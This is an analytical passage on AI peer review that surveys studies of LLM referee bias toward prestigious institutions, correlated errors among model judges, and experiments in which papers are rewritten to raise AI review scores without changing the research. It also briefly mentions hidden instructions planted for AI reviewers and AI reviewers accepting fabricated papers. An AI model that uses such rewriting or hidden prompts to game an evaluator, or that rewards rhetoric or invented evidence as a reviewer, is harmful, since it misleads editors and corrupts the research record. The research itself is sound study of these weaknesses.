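If AI referees preferred familiar conclusions, the effects could go beyond a few disappointed authors. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) works this out in a mathematical model. An AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer to a question, and accepts a dissenting paper with probability *r*, whether or not that paper is right. Suppose the AI's answer is wrong, and a share *q* of independent researchers have found the right one. Correct papers then make up a minority of the published literature whenever

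*r* < (1 − *q*)/*q*.

With *q* at 0.8, the threshold is 0.25. If the AI accepted a fifth of dissenting papers, then for every 100 submissions it would publish 16 of the 80 correct papers and all 20 of the wrong ones. Anyone who followed the majority of published papers would get the wrong answer, even though four in five researchers were right. No study has measured *r* for a real system, and the assumption that the referee accepts every agreeing paper is extreme. But the example shows why how a referee treats surprising results matters more when every journal relies on the same referee.

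### Names and universities

Human reviewers favour famous authors, and models may do the same because they learn from text that people wrote. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested for this bias with a method that economists use to study discrimination by employers, in which they send out matching CVs under different names and count the replies. Howell and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, and varied the author's name and university. They used 40 invented names, chosen to signal gender and ethnicity, and four real universities. They paired Harvard and Stanford with less prestigious universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. The model assessed every combination 50 times for each of five tasks, which gave 402,500 responses in total, including those for anonymous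 versions of the papers.

Papers from the less prestigious universities got lower scores, by about 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. The chance that the reviewer would recommend rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. The statistical evidence is much stronger for the score penalty than for the rise in rejections. The editor's scores were lower in the physical, biological and social sciences, and these results remained significant after correction for the large number of tests. Average differences by gender or race were at most 0.3% of the score. But women at the less prestigious universities faced an extra penalty, relative to men, that women at Harvard and Stanford did not. This difference was 1.6 percentage points in recommended rejections and also remained significant after the correction.

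A 1% penalty is less than a point on the 100-point scale and would change nothing for most papers. Near a cut-off, it can decide which papers get through, particularly if scores bunch together, as they do in AI-written reviews at real conferences. The test used papers good enough for *PNAS*, few of which were close to rejection, so the effect on ordinary submissions could be larger. It also used a single model from July 2024, and newer models may behave differently. Howell and colleagues did not have people assess the same papers, so their results can't show whether replacing human reviewers with AI would make a journal more or less fair.

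Other tests had similar results. Howell and colleagues cite one on more than 1,000 economics papers, in which models rated the same papers higher with the names of prominent men and elite institutions than without names. In another, nine models favoured highly ranked institutions when they reviewed machine learning papers, while gender effects were smaller and varied by model. Howell and colleagues suggest that companies have trained their models to avoid bias by gender and race but not by prestige.

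Removing the names is the obvious remedy, but a model may still recognize a paper. GPT-4o-mini identified who had really written six of the ten papers Howell and colleagues used, apparently because its training data included preprints or news reports about them. This casts doubt on the researchers' view that anonymity should work better with a model than with human reviewers, who often guess who wrote a paper. They had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the writers, which a journal can hardly do for every submission. Hiding names should still help with papers that have never been public.

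### Nine judges and two votes

A widely used model repeats the same errors everywhere, whereas human errors differ from reviewer to reviewer. The same error can therefore affect a paper at one journal after another. Shared errors can also bias the averages that make AI scores attractive as indicators. Suppose a model's errors on single papers are typically half a star. If they are independent, the error in the average for a department with 100 papers is about 0.05 of a star. Now suppose the model also scores every qualitative study 0.2 of a star too low. A department that does only qualitative research loses the full 0.2, however many papers it submits. Agreement on average is therefore enough for comparing departments only if shared errors are small or affect all departments equally.

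Using several models helps less than one might expect, because averaging leaves shared errors in place, as it does with repeated runs of one model. If the errors of *n* judges correlate at *ρ* with one another, the panel is worth only *m* independent judges, where

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. When the task was to choose the better of two answers, the models' errors correlated at 0.44, so the nine judges counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two votes. The main test was to classify one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. The correlation there was 0.39, and the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Adding more models of the same kind would achieve little, because at a correlation of 0.44 even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.3 votes.

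Choosing models from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. The most closely correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People share errors too, but less so. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on such tasks.

An editor may rely on AI verdicts without knowing it. In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, an editor describes receiving two reports on the same paper with much the same structure. Both ended by suggesting work on the paper's ethical contribution, to which the author had already devoted a paragraph. The editor later suspected that AI had written large parts of both. If so, the two reports seemed to confirm each other but amounted to little more than one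 opinion.

Kohli's exact numbers may not carry over to research papers, because the tasks involved short pieces of text and the correct answer in the main test was whatever most of 100 people had said. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real reviewing. In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI reviewers. The AI reviewers did well individually. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and backed by evidence, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

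But the AI reviewers' criticisms were much more alike, with an overlap of 21% between two AI reviewers compared with 3% between two human ones. Overlap is not always bad, since two models may both report the same genuine flaw. The 16 recurring weaknesses that Kim and colleagues identified from the scientists' comments on the AI reviews are more troubling. The human reviewers did not share these weaknesses, which included ignorance of a subfield's conventions and losing track of material spread over several files. Adding a second AI reviewer is unlikely to make up for them.

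The psychology test was more encouraging. The best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, but all the systems together found 93, so the others caught some that the best one missed. This is compatible with Kohli's result, because only one model has to notice an error for a person to be able to check it, whereas a majority verdict from nine models needs at least five of them to be right about the same paper. A journal could therefore gain a good deal by running several models to look for errors, and much less by letting them vote on acceptance. However, somebody would also have to check every model's false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

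## Whether authors will write for the machine

If a model judges a paper largely by what its authors say in the abstract, they can most easily raise its score by claiming more there. Thelwall predicted in 2025 that authors would overclaim as much as they could get away with once the scores mattered, and that reviewers and editors would have to restrain them. He also noted that editors might not want to if journals were ranked by the average AI score of their articles, because a journal could then rise by letting its authors exaggerate. Abstracts would then be less informative, and the scores might become less accurate.

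Citation targets mostly changed what researchers worked on and where they published. Overselling to a model would be easier than collecting citations, because authors control every word of their own abstracts but need other researchers to write papers that cite them. A citation strategy also takes years to show results, while a model can score a draft in seconds and rescore it after each change. Self-citation is just as easy, but anyone can count self-citations and subtract them. Rewording meant to raise a model's score can't be identified this way, because all authors reword their abstracts.

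Chasing AI scores would also do different damage from chasing citations, which may lead authors to do less useful research. An author who chases AI scores can do the same research and describe it misleadingly, which wastes less effort but makes the published record harder to trust. Authors do have some reason not to exaggerate, because their colleagues read abstracts too.

### Claims, long sentences and AI scores

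Authors were already overselling their work before models began scoring it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of the same article. Outside the social sciences and humanities, they tended to state it more strongly in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion. A model given only the abstract therefore often gets one of the most confident versions of the result.

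It is harder to establish whether that confidence raises an article's score. Kousha and Thelwall searched the abstracts of about 99,000 REF articles for 282 phrases that signal a claim of novelty, such as "the first time". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one. On average, ChatGPT scored these articles 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher than the rest, depending on the subject group. In the health and life sciences, its separate score for originality was 0.12 stars higher, while its score for rigour hardly differed. The scores are so close together that a tenth of a star could move an article some way up a ranking.

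Articles with novelty phrases may deserve their higher scores, since researchers who do original work have good reason to call it new. Kousha and Thelwall tried to check this by comparing each article's ChatGPT rank with the rank of its department's average REF score. In 33 of the 34 fields, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases higher, relative to their departments' ranks, than articles without them. But even a perfect judge would rank a department's more original articles above its average, so the comparison cannot show whether ChatGPT was responding to originality or to the claim of originality. Kousha and Thelwall do not say that adding a phrase would raise a score. All the articles also predate ChatGPT, so none of their authors were writing for it.

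*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* compared ChatGPT's scores with Thelwall's own estimates of quality for 500 articles in each of six health and life science fields. In all six, longer sentences were more strongly associated with higher scores from ChatGPT than from Thelwall. In clinical medicine, the correlation was 0.31 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for Thelwall. This suggests that ChatGPT gives dense prose more credit than a human reader would, although one person's estimates are weak evidence for this.

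### Rewriting only the abstract

In 2026, several groups reworded papers, mostly on machine learning, without changing the research, to test whether wording alone raises a score.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstracts of 100 papers. ICLR had rejected 40, a conference for AI-generated research had rejected 40, and *Nature Communications* had published 20. In the conference papers, the abstract made up about 3.5% of the text. The researchers tried three kinds of new abstract: a paraphrase, a new, faithful summary of the paper, and an exaggerated version. Gemini 3 Flash or GPT 5.4 Mini reviewed each paper eight times before the change and eight times after. The researchers counted a change as a success only if the average rating rose by a statistically significant amount.

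At least one of the three kinds of abstract succeeded for about 38% of the 80 rejected papers. In those cases, the rating rose by an average of 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. But with three attempts at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone could produce a success for up to 15% of papers. The averages also leave out the papers for which no abstract succeeded. If those papers' ratings had not changed, the average gain across all 80 would have been between a third and a half of a point.

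The published articles were harder to improve. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried only the new abstract on them, and it succeeded for 20% with Gemini and 5% with GPT. The GPT result is what chance would produce. These articles were about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract was an even smaller part of what the model read.

That suggests a greater risk for the AI scores that Thelwall studies, because a model that scores only titles and abstracts has no other text to offset an inflated claim. However, these experiments tested AI reviews of whole papers, so the size of that risk is unknown.

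Faithful summaries succeeded more often than exaggerated ones, which complicates Thelwall's prediction. An editor who checked abstracts for false claims would therefore miss much of the problem. The AI reviewers also raised their ratings for soundness and contribution more than their ratings for presentation, although the methods and results had not changed. Better prose does not seem to explain this, because the summaries were slightly less fluent than the originals on the researchers' measure.

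Ordinary AI paraphrasing probably has a much smaller effect. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) tested 640 manuscripts that conferences had not accepted, with older models as reviewers (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4). Under ICLR's criteria, plain paraphrases of the abstract raised the average score only from 4.2 to 4.6 out of ten. When the paraphrasing model could learn from the reviewers' scores, the average rose to between 5.2 and 6.4. Three doctoral students compared 64 of these abstracts with the originals and judged that the rewritten versions kept the meaning about as well as the plain paraphrases did.

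So most of the gain came from searching for wording that the reviewer scored highly, and AI editing alone contributed little. Kaneko also found that abstracts tuned to one model scored well above the originals when other models reviewed them, so a journal could make gaming harder by keeping its reviewing model secret, but could not prevent it. Paraphrasing every submission with another model before review removed part of the advantage, though a journal might find it awkward to judge papers in words their authors had not written.

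### Rewriting whole papers

Baumann and colleagues had GPT models rewrite 60 ICLR papers in full, guided by an AI review of each paper. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support, so the experiment tested more than presentation. It also suggests that AI reviewers did not penalise the unsupported additions enough to cancel the gain.

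*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) ran a stricter test, using only revisions that change how a paper reads but not its data, methods or results. The researchers' system revised more than 500 unpublished preprints over several rounds, guided by the AI reviewers' comments. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and 75% of the papers gained at least one point. The average gain was 1.47 with Claude Sonnet 4, 1.24 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 with GPT-5-mini.

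Changing how a paper described its contribution and its place in the field worked better than polishing sentences or tidying tables. In one case, the AI reviewer had criticised a paper for using only two datasets. The revised text described the same two datasets as complementary, and the reviewer then listed this as a strength. The paper's rating rose from 3 to 6 without any new experiments. A human reviewer might also be misled, but reviewers are supposed to check this kind of claim.

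Revision did not always sway the AI reviewers, though. Perceived strengths improved in 86% of the rounds, but criticism became harsher in 32%, so trying to explain a weakness away was risky. Papers with concrete gaps in their experiments tended to level off at a score of 5.0 to 5.5, however much the system revised them.

On a subset of the papers, Yang and colleagues also tried an AI agent that revised each paper repeatedly without aiming to game the reviewer. It raised scores by 0.90 with Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1.53 and 1.02 for the system built to raise them. An author who keeps asking a model for criticism and acting on it could therefore get more than half of that system's gain without intending to game the reviewer. Anyone enforcing a rule against gaming would have to distinguish that author from one who meant to game the reviewer, and the two might submit very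 similar papers.

### How much is luck

AI scores vary from one run to the next, so some papers will score higher the second time even if nobody edits them. Hatzel and colleagues put 984 papers through up to ten rounds of superficial edits, using Qwen3.6-35B, a model anyone can download, as both editor and reviewer. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. When the model scored the unedited papers again, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%. On this comparison, the edits account for about nine of the 36 percentage points.

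This effect is much smaller than the one Yang and colleagues found. This may be partly because Hatzel and colleagues compared the first version of each paper with the last, whereas Yang and colleagues' system kept a new version only if it scored higher than the previous best. Selecting versions this way raises scores partly through luck. The reviewing models and the permitted edits also differed, so the two results do not contradict each other.

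Hatzel and colleagues also let the editing model fabricate evidence. Again 36% of the papers scored higher, but 28% scored lower, so the overall result was worse than with superficial edits. They suggest that the invented material may have clashed with the rest of the paper, or that the model's safeguards may have kept it from inventing much. The first explanation would be encouraging for AI review, because it would mean the AI reviewers detected the contradictions.

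### Caution costs more than boldness gains

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment, in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 along six dimensions of style, in both directions. For example, one version claimed novelty more boldly and another more cautiously. Five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the rewritten papers on a ten-point scale. The table shows the average change in score from the original for four of the dimensions.

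| What the rewrite changed | Bolder or more elaborate | More cautious or plainer |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the conclusions | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Vocabulary and sentence structure | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Authors lost more by being cautious about novelty than they gained by being bold. This is worrying because careful authors would lose marks even if nobody tried to cheat. The vocabulary results are more reassuring, since they suggest that newer models reading whole papers give little or no credit for elaborate prose, although older ChatGPT models gave higher scores to abstracts with long sentences.

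Papers with low initial AI scores tended to score higher after rewriting, and papers with high initial scores tended to score lower. Chance would produce much the same pattern, since a paper that happens to get an unusually low score will usually do better next time. This effect did not produce the differences in the table, because both versions of each paper were rewritten from the same original.

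Li, Wang and colleagues tried stricter instructions that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewing models not to reward presentation for its own sake. Scores fell by an average of 1.36 points, but the effect of rewriting on scores did not consistently shrink.

Better reviewing models may do more than better instructions to keep bolder or more elaborate writing from raising scores. When Opus 4.8 rewrote a paper to be bolder or more elaborate in all six respects at once, the three lighter reviewing models raised their scores by an average of about 0.5 points, while GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 raised theirs by about 0.2. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the five reviewers raised their scores by an average of 0.03 points.

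But a small change in the average score can affect many decisions. Under the standard instructions, the Opus rewrites increased the share of papers that GPT-5.5 rated 6 or higher, enough for a weak acceptance, by 11 percentage points. None of the lighter models showed as large an increase under those instructions, even though their average scores rose by more. A conference that switched to a stronger model would therefore have to test it near the acceptance line rather than rely on the average.

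### Would people be any harder to sway?

Human reviewers also respond to style, as the experiment on non-native English cited by Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggests. The rewriting experiments measured only changes in AI scores, so they cannot show whether models are easier to sway than people. Hatzel and colleagues note that the best test would be to have human reviewers assess the edited papers too. If people raised their scores by as much as the models did, the case against AI reviewers would be much weaker.

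Baumann and colleagues reply that gaming, like error, spreads further when journals share a model. A rewrite that wins over the model may work at every journal that uses it, while an author who wins over one human reviewer may not win over the next. Authors can also try 50 versions of an abstract on a model before submitting, which no human reviewer would tolerate. Even if people and models were equally easy to sway, authors would find it easier to learn how to sway a model.

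A second reply is that many of the rewritten papers may really be better. Reviewers should give credit for a clear account of what a study found, and a researcher with weak English may need help to write one. If a rewrite lets that researcher's work be judged on equal terms, the higher score corrects an unfair one. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable but object to automatic rewriting that no author has checked.

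This reply is persuasive for whole papers, where a clearer explanation of the method might rightly change a reviewer's opinion of it. It is less persuasive for the experiments on abstracts, because the reviewing model was given the full methods and results both times. A new abstract was therefore little reason to rate the study as more sound.

Even an honest improvement may not benefit authors for long. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions and every paper's score rises by half a point, the same papers get in as before. Authors then have to rewrite to keep their place, and those who prefer cautious wording fall behind. Li, Zhang and colleagues worry that richer groups could buy an advantage, because spending about 17 times as much on one paper raised its rating by roughly another point. But their basic version cost only about $1 per paper, so the more expensive one would cost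 about $17. At those prices, an author's willingness to write for the machine probably matters more than money.

### What authors have done so far

The experiments show that gaming is possible, but not that authors do it, because researchers did all the rewriting. The clearest evidence of real attempts is that some scientists have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, a much cruder method that most conferences forbid. There is no comparable evidence on how many authors tune their visible text to AI scores, and this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

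Far more is known about authors' use of AI to write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They treated authors as AI users from their first paper with such signs, and compared them with similar authors whose papers showed none. Users' output rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (mainly the social sciences and law).

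The increase was largest for researchers who probably find it hardest to write in English. It ranged from 43% to 89% across the three sites for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This is the best evidence that AI writing tools help people whose first language is not English, though it measures the quantity of their writing, not its quality.

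The figures do not prove that AI caused the increase, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers who were about to become more productive may also have been keener to try the new tools. An author who posts more papers also has more chances to trigger the detector, so a busy period could look like the result of adopting AI.

The researchers also found that, among papers without signs of AI use, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. The opposite was true of AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal for promotional language. The reversal also appeared in the scores that reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, so it does not depend on using publication as the measure of quality.

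Kusumegi and colleagues argue that complex, polished prose was a rough sign of careful work because it took effort and command of a subject, and that it stops being one when a model can produce it in seconds. That explains why the relationship between complex prose and careful work would disappear, but not why it would reverse. Perhaps authors with weaker work rely more heavily on AI, or leave more of its dense prose unedited. The data are not sufficient to determine this, and they come from the first generation of ChatGPT-era tools.

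These authors were probably not writing for AI reviewers, which were rare until mid-2024. The reversal still matters for AI scores. ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles with long sentences, but those articles all date from before its release, when complex writing still tended to accompany better work. An AI evaluator that learnt to reward complex writing would now favour a feature that goes with weaker work in AI-assisted papers. Human reviewers who treated polish as a sign of quality have the same problem. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that reviewers will rely on the reputation of the author or university instead, which would hurt many of the researchers whom AI writing tools have helped most.

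### Papers that read alike

If authors all revise their papers to score well with the same few models, the papers may become more alike. Baumann and colleagues measured this by comparing the abstracts and introductions of the 60 papers in their study before and after rewriting. The average similarity between two papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529, on a scale where 1 means identical. The original pairs' scores varied little, so if they followed a normal distribution, the average rewritten pair was more alike than about 85% of the original pairs.

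The comparison cannot show that AI reviewing caused the convergence, because GPT models did all the rewriting. Papers edited by the same models would probably grow more alike even if only people reviewed them. The measure again mixes wording with content, but the research in the 60 papers stayed the same, so most of the change must be in how the papers presented it. That is less serious than researchers converging on the same questions, which is a greater worry with grant proposals because the idea itself can still change.

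AI could make papers sound more alike even as their authors draw on a wider range of earlier work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who had adopted AI were about 12% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were on average 0.38 years newer and no more highly cited than before.

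## Whether AI papers and AI reviews reinforce each other

Authors and reviewers have their own reasons for using AI, but one group's use may encourage the other's. When AI makes papers easier to produce, authors submit more of them. Reviewers then have less time for each paper, so they skim it or have a model review it. Hurried or delegated reviewing favors papers that look complete over papers that would hold up if checked, which gives authors a reason to produce more papers that only look complete. If each of these steps happens, peer review could get steadily worse even though nobody behaves unreasonably.

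A similar loop can occur without AI. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, built a mathematical model in which authors know roughly how good their papers are and submit to a leading journal only if the chance of acceptance justifies the effort. If acceptance is worth five times the effort of submitting, authors send in any paper with at least a 20% chance. Few weak papers have that much of a chance when reviewers are accurate. But as submissions grow, editors have to ask more of their best reviewers or turn to less qualified ones. Reviews become less accurate, more weak papers have at least a 20% chance, and submissions grow again. AI could speed this up by making papers easier to write and by letting reviewers send in convincing reports on papers they have barely read.

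### Which links researchers have measured

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 papers and official records on how AI is changing the writing and reviewing of research. It found evidence for several separate links, but few studies that follow a complete sequence of action and response.

AI clearly makes papers cheaper to produce. An automated system called FARS has produced 166 complete papers on machine learning. In structured reviews of 140 of them, the average score was 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's, and only 16 (11.4%) averaged at least 6, roughly a weak acceptance. A human researcher could not accept that success rate, but the owner of a cheap automated system might, because other people do much of the work created by the failures. At three reviews each, the other 124 papers would require 372 reviews.

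How much AI has raised researchers' output is less certain. Kusumegi and colleagues found large increases, but their method may count authors as AI users because they publish a lot. According to Wang and colleagues, critics have since simulated authors whose use of AI had no effect on their output and found similar increases, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and much of the increase came from manuscripts with strong signs of AI use. At ICLR, an AI conference, annual growth in submissions accelerated from 25% to 59%. ChatGPT also drew more people into AI research, so the growth at ICLR is weak evidence that AI writing tools were responsible. The increase at *Organization Science* is better evidence, but it comes from only one journal, and the researchers relied on a commercial detector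 to identify AI use.

There is less evidence that the extra papers have made reviewers careless. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, analysed first-round ratings at ICLR as the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 40,458 for 2027. Careless reviewers should disagree more about the same paper. Between 2023 and 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, reviewers disagreed slightly less. But the papers' ratings drew closer together, so a review gave less information about how one paper compared with another. Clear acceptances fell from 12.0% of ratings to 7.8%. Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether the new papers were mostly middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks. Steady agreement also does not prove that reviewers took care, since reviewers who all relied on the same model would agree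 too.

The load may have had a clearer effect on the conference's procedures. By early November 2026, papers for ICLR 2027 had an average of 3.09 reviews, down from about four, and the rating scale had four levels instead of six. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated how these changes affect which papers are accepted, counting a paper as deserving if it would rank in the top 32% over many independent reviews. In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that were deserving fell from 63.9% under the 2026 conditions to 58.5% under the 2027 conditions. Fewer reviews and the coarser scale accounted for 4.7 of the 5.4 percentage points. They interpret the changes as a response to the surge in papers, but say they cannot tell from their data whether AI caused it.

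Reviewers increasingly use AI, but nobody has shown that overwork is the reason. Reviewers can also use AI without delegating their judgement to it. In a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, looser rules on reviewers' use of AI had almost no effect on scores or decisions. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) describes how delegation could go unnoticed. In its mathematical model, convincing AI-written reports make people more willing to accept invitations to review, but fewer of them actually evaluate the paper, so an editor who counted only completed reports would think the shortage of reviewers was over.

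The last link is that AI reviewing rewards papers that suit it. Experiments show that authors can raise a paper's AI review scores by rewriting it, without improving the research. *BadScientist* (2025) tested an extreme case, in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI reviewers based on o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, all 2025 models, accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. The 82% comes from the most successful setup, and no human took part in the decisions, so it is weak evidence of how many such papers a real conference would accept.

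Whether authors change their research in response to AI review is mostly conjecture. In a randomised experiment with 31,020 preprints, cited by Wang and colleagues, tailored AI comments raised the share that authors revised within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group. But this doesn't show whether authors choose safer topics because a model will review their work.

Wang and colleagues also describe a slower loop, in which AI systems learn from earlier papers, reviews and decisions. One team built a system that filters new research ideas using an evaluator trained on past conference reviews. Old reviewing habits could therefore influence which studies get started. Researchers have not yet traced a particular AI-assisted paper or review through a later system to a publication decision.

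### An apparent preference for AI papers

The loop would be stronger if AI reviewers preferred AI writing. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for such a preference in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML in 2024 and 2025. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from AI, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. By this measure, 3.31% of papers and 26.65% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted, and the share for reviews had almost doubled in a year. The figure for papers probably misses many papers whose authors used AI only for an abstract or introduction.

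The table shows the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Paper not classed as AI-assisted | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

Scores in AI-assisted reviews were higher than in human reviews by 0.25 points for papers with little AI text and by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. The 0.38-point difference looks like a bonus for AI writing.

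Most of the bonus disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. The bonus was only 0.096 points among the 10,945 papers that had both kinds of review, and that could be due to chance. They found no significant preference among accepted papers.

AI-assisted reviews probably appear to favour AI-assisted papers because those papers are weaker on average. AI-assisted reviews rated weak papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, whether or not the papers were AI-assisted, but rated good papers about the same. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, and 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher. This difference in quality could produce the pattern without any favouritism. If AI-assisted reviews added half a point to every weak paper and nothing to the rest, and 80% of AI-assisted papers were weak compared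 with 40% of other papers, the AI-assisted papers would gain 0.4 points on average and the others 0.2.

The question is not completely settled, because one of the analyses still found a preference of about half a point among papers of middling quality. The comparison within papers did not confirm this, but it included only about 65 AI-assisted papers in each of the two middle quality bands.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write complete reviews of 540 papers from ICLR 2025. It rated nearly all of them between 6 and 7, whatever the human reviewers thought. This bunching of scores, called rating compression, makes strong and weak papers look alike. Reviewers who used AI at the actual conference distinguished between papers much better. They may have lowered the model's ratings, asked it to be more critical, or used it only to write up their own views.

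Rating compression is enough to make AI papers and AI reviews reinforce each other, even if AI reviewers don't favor AI writing. If reviewers give a careful study and a hasty one the same 6, the extra months spent on the careful study don't raise its score. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might distinguish better between papers, but the ratings from the harshest model in Hamroun's test were just as uninformative.

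AI-assisted reviews tend to give middling scores, which could partly explain why ICLR's ratings bunched together. The explanation does not fit perfectly, because leniency towards weak papers should also have reduced the share of low ratings, which stayed near a third from 2023 to 2025.

Area chairs' use of AI could also help weak papers. At ICLR 2025, area chairs had AI assistance with up to 49% of the summaries justifying their recommendations. Among papers with similar scores, those with AI-assisted summaries had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. But the area chairs were probably not copying a model's decisions. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers, it accepted 19.1%, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. Area chairs may simply use AI more often for acceptances, which are easier to write up than rejections.

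### A model with two stable outcomes

In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when such a loop would take hold. Authors in the model choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers are likely to reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is harder to predict. Reviewers choose between proxy assessment and careful assessment. In proxy assessment they judge by easily spotted signs of merit, such as polish or a familiar set of experiments, and in careful assessment they check the important claims. Both people and AI systems can take any of these four approaches.

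Let *x* be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research and *y* the share of assessments that rely on proxies. Both lie between 0 and 1, and they change over time *t* as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*α* + *βy*)

d*y*/d*t* = *ρy*(1 − *y*)(*γ* + *κx*)

Acceptance-oriented research has an advantage of *α* + *βy* over exploratory research for authors. The constant *α* is this advantage when every assessment is careful. It combines the lower cost of acceptance-oriented research with the difference in the chance of acceptance, so it is negative if careful reviewers favour exploratory research enough to outweigh its higher cost. The constant *β* is how much the advantage grows as proxy assessment spreads from no reviews to all of them.

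For reviewers, the advantage of proxy assessment over careful assessment is *γ* + *κx*. Here *γ* is the advantage when no author does acceptance-oriented research, which equals the value of the time saved minus what the reviewer loses by judging less accurately. The constant *κ* is how much the advantage grows as acceptance-oriented research spreads to all authors, because having more papers to review makes saving time more attractive. Finally, *ρ* is how quickly reviewers change their habits compared with authors.

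The factors *x*(1 − *x*) and *y*(1 − *y*) represent imitation. People copy whichever option works better, and this copying is fastest when both options are common and stops when one has disappeared.

Two outcomes are stable if *α* and *γ* are negative while *α* + *β* and *γ* + *κ* are positive. When most research is exploratory and most reviewing is careful, anyone who takes a shortcut does worse, so *x* and *y* fall towards 0. When most authors and reviewers take shortcuts, shortcuts become the better choice, so *x* and *y* rise towards 1. No one then gains by changing alone, because an author who switches to exploratory research meets reviewers who do not reward it, and a reviewer who starts checking claims faces too many papers to check.

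Where a community ends up depends on where it starts. With *ρ* = 1, *γ* = −1, *κ* = 2, *α* = −1 and *β* = 2, values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, acceptance-oriented research has an advantage if *y* is above 0.5, and proxy assessment has an advantage if *x* is above 0.5. The line *x* + *y* = 1 separates communities that end in careful review from those that end in proxy assessment. At *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0.4, both advantages are −1 + 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, so both shortcuts decline and the community returns to careful review.

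Now suppose AI makes acceptance-oriented papers cheaper, so that *α* rises from −1 to −0.4. Exploratory research still pays better under careful review, but acceptance-oriented research pays as soon as a fifth of assessments rely on proxies. The boundary becomes a curve, and the general formula that Liu and colleagues derived for it gives

4*x*(1 − *x*) = (*y*/0.2)^0.4 × ((1 − *y*)/0.8)^1.6.

At *y* = 0.4 the right-hand side is 0.83, which puts the boundary at an *x* of about 0.30. (The equation's second solution, above 0.5, is not part of the boundary.) The same community, with *x* still at 0.4, is now above the boundary and shifts to proxy assessment.

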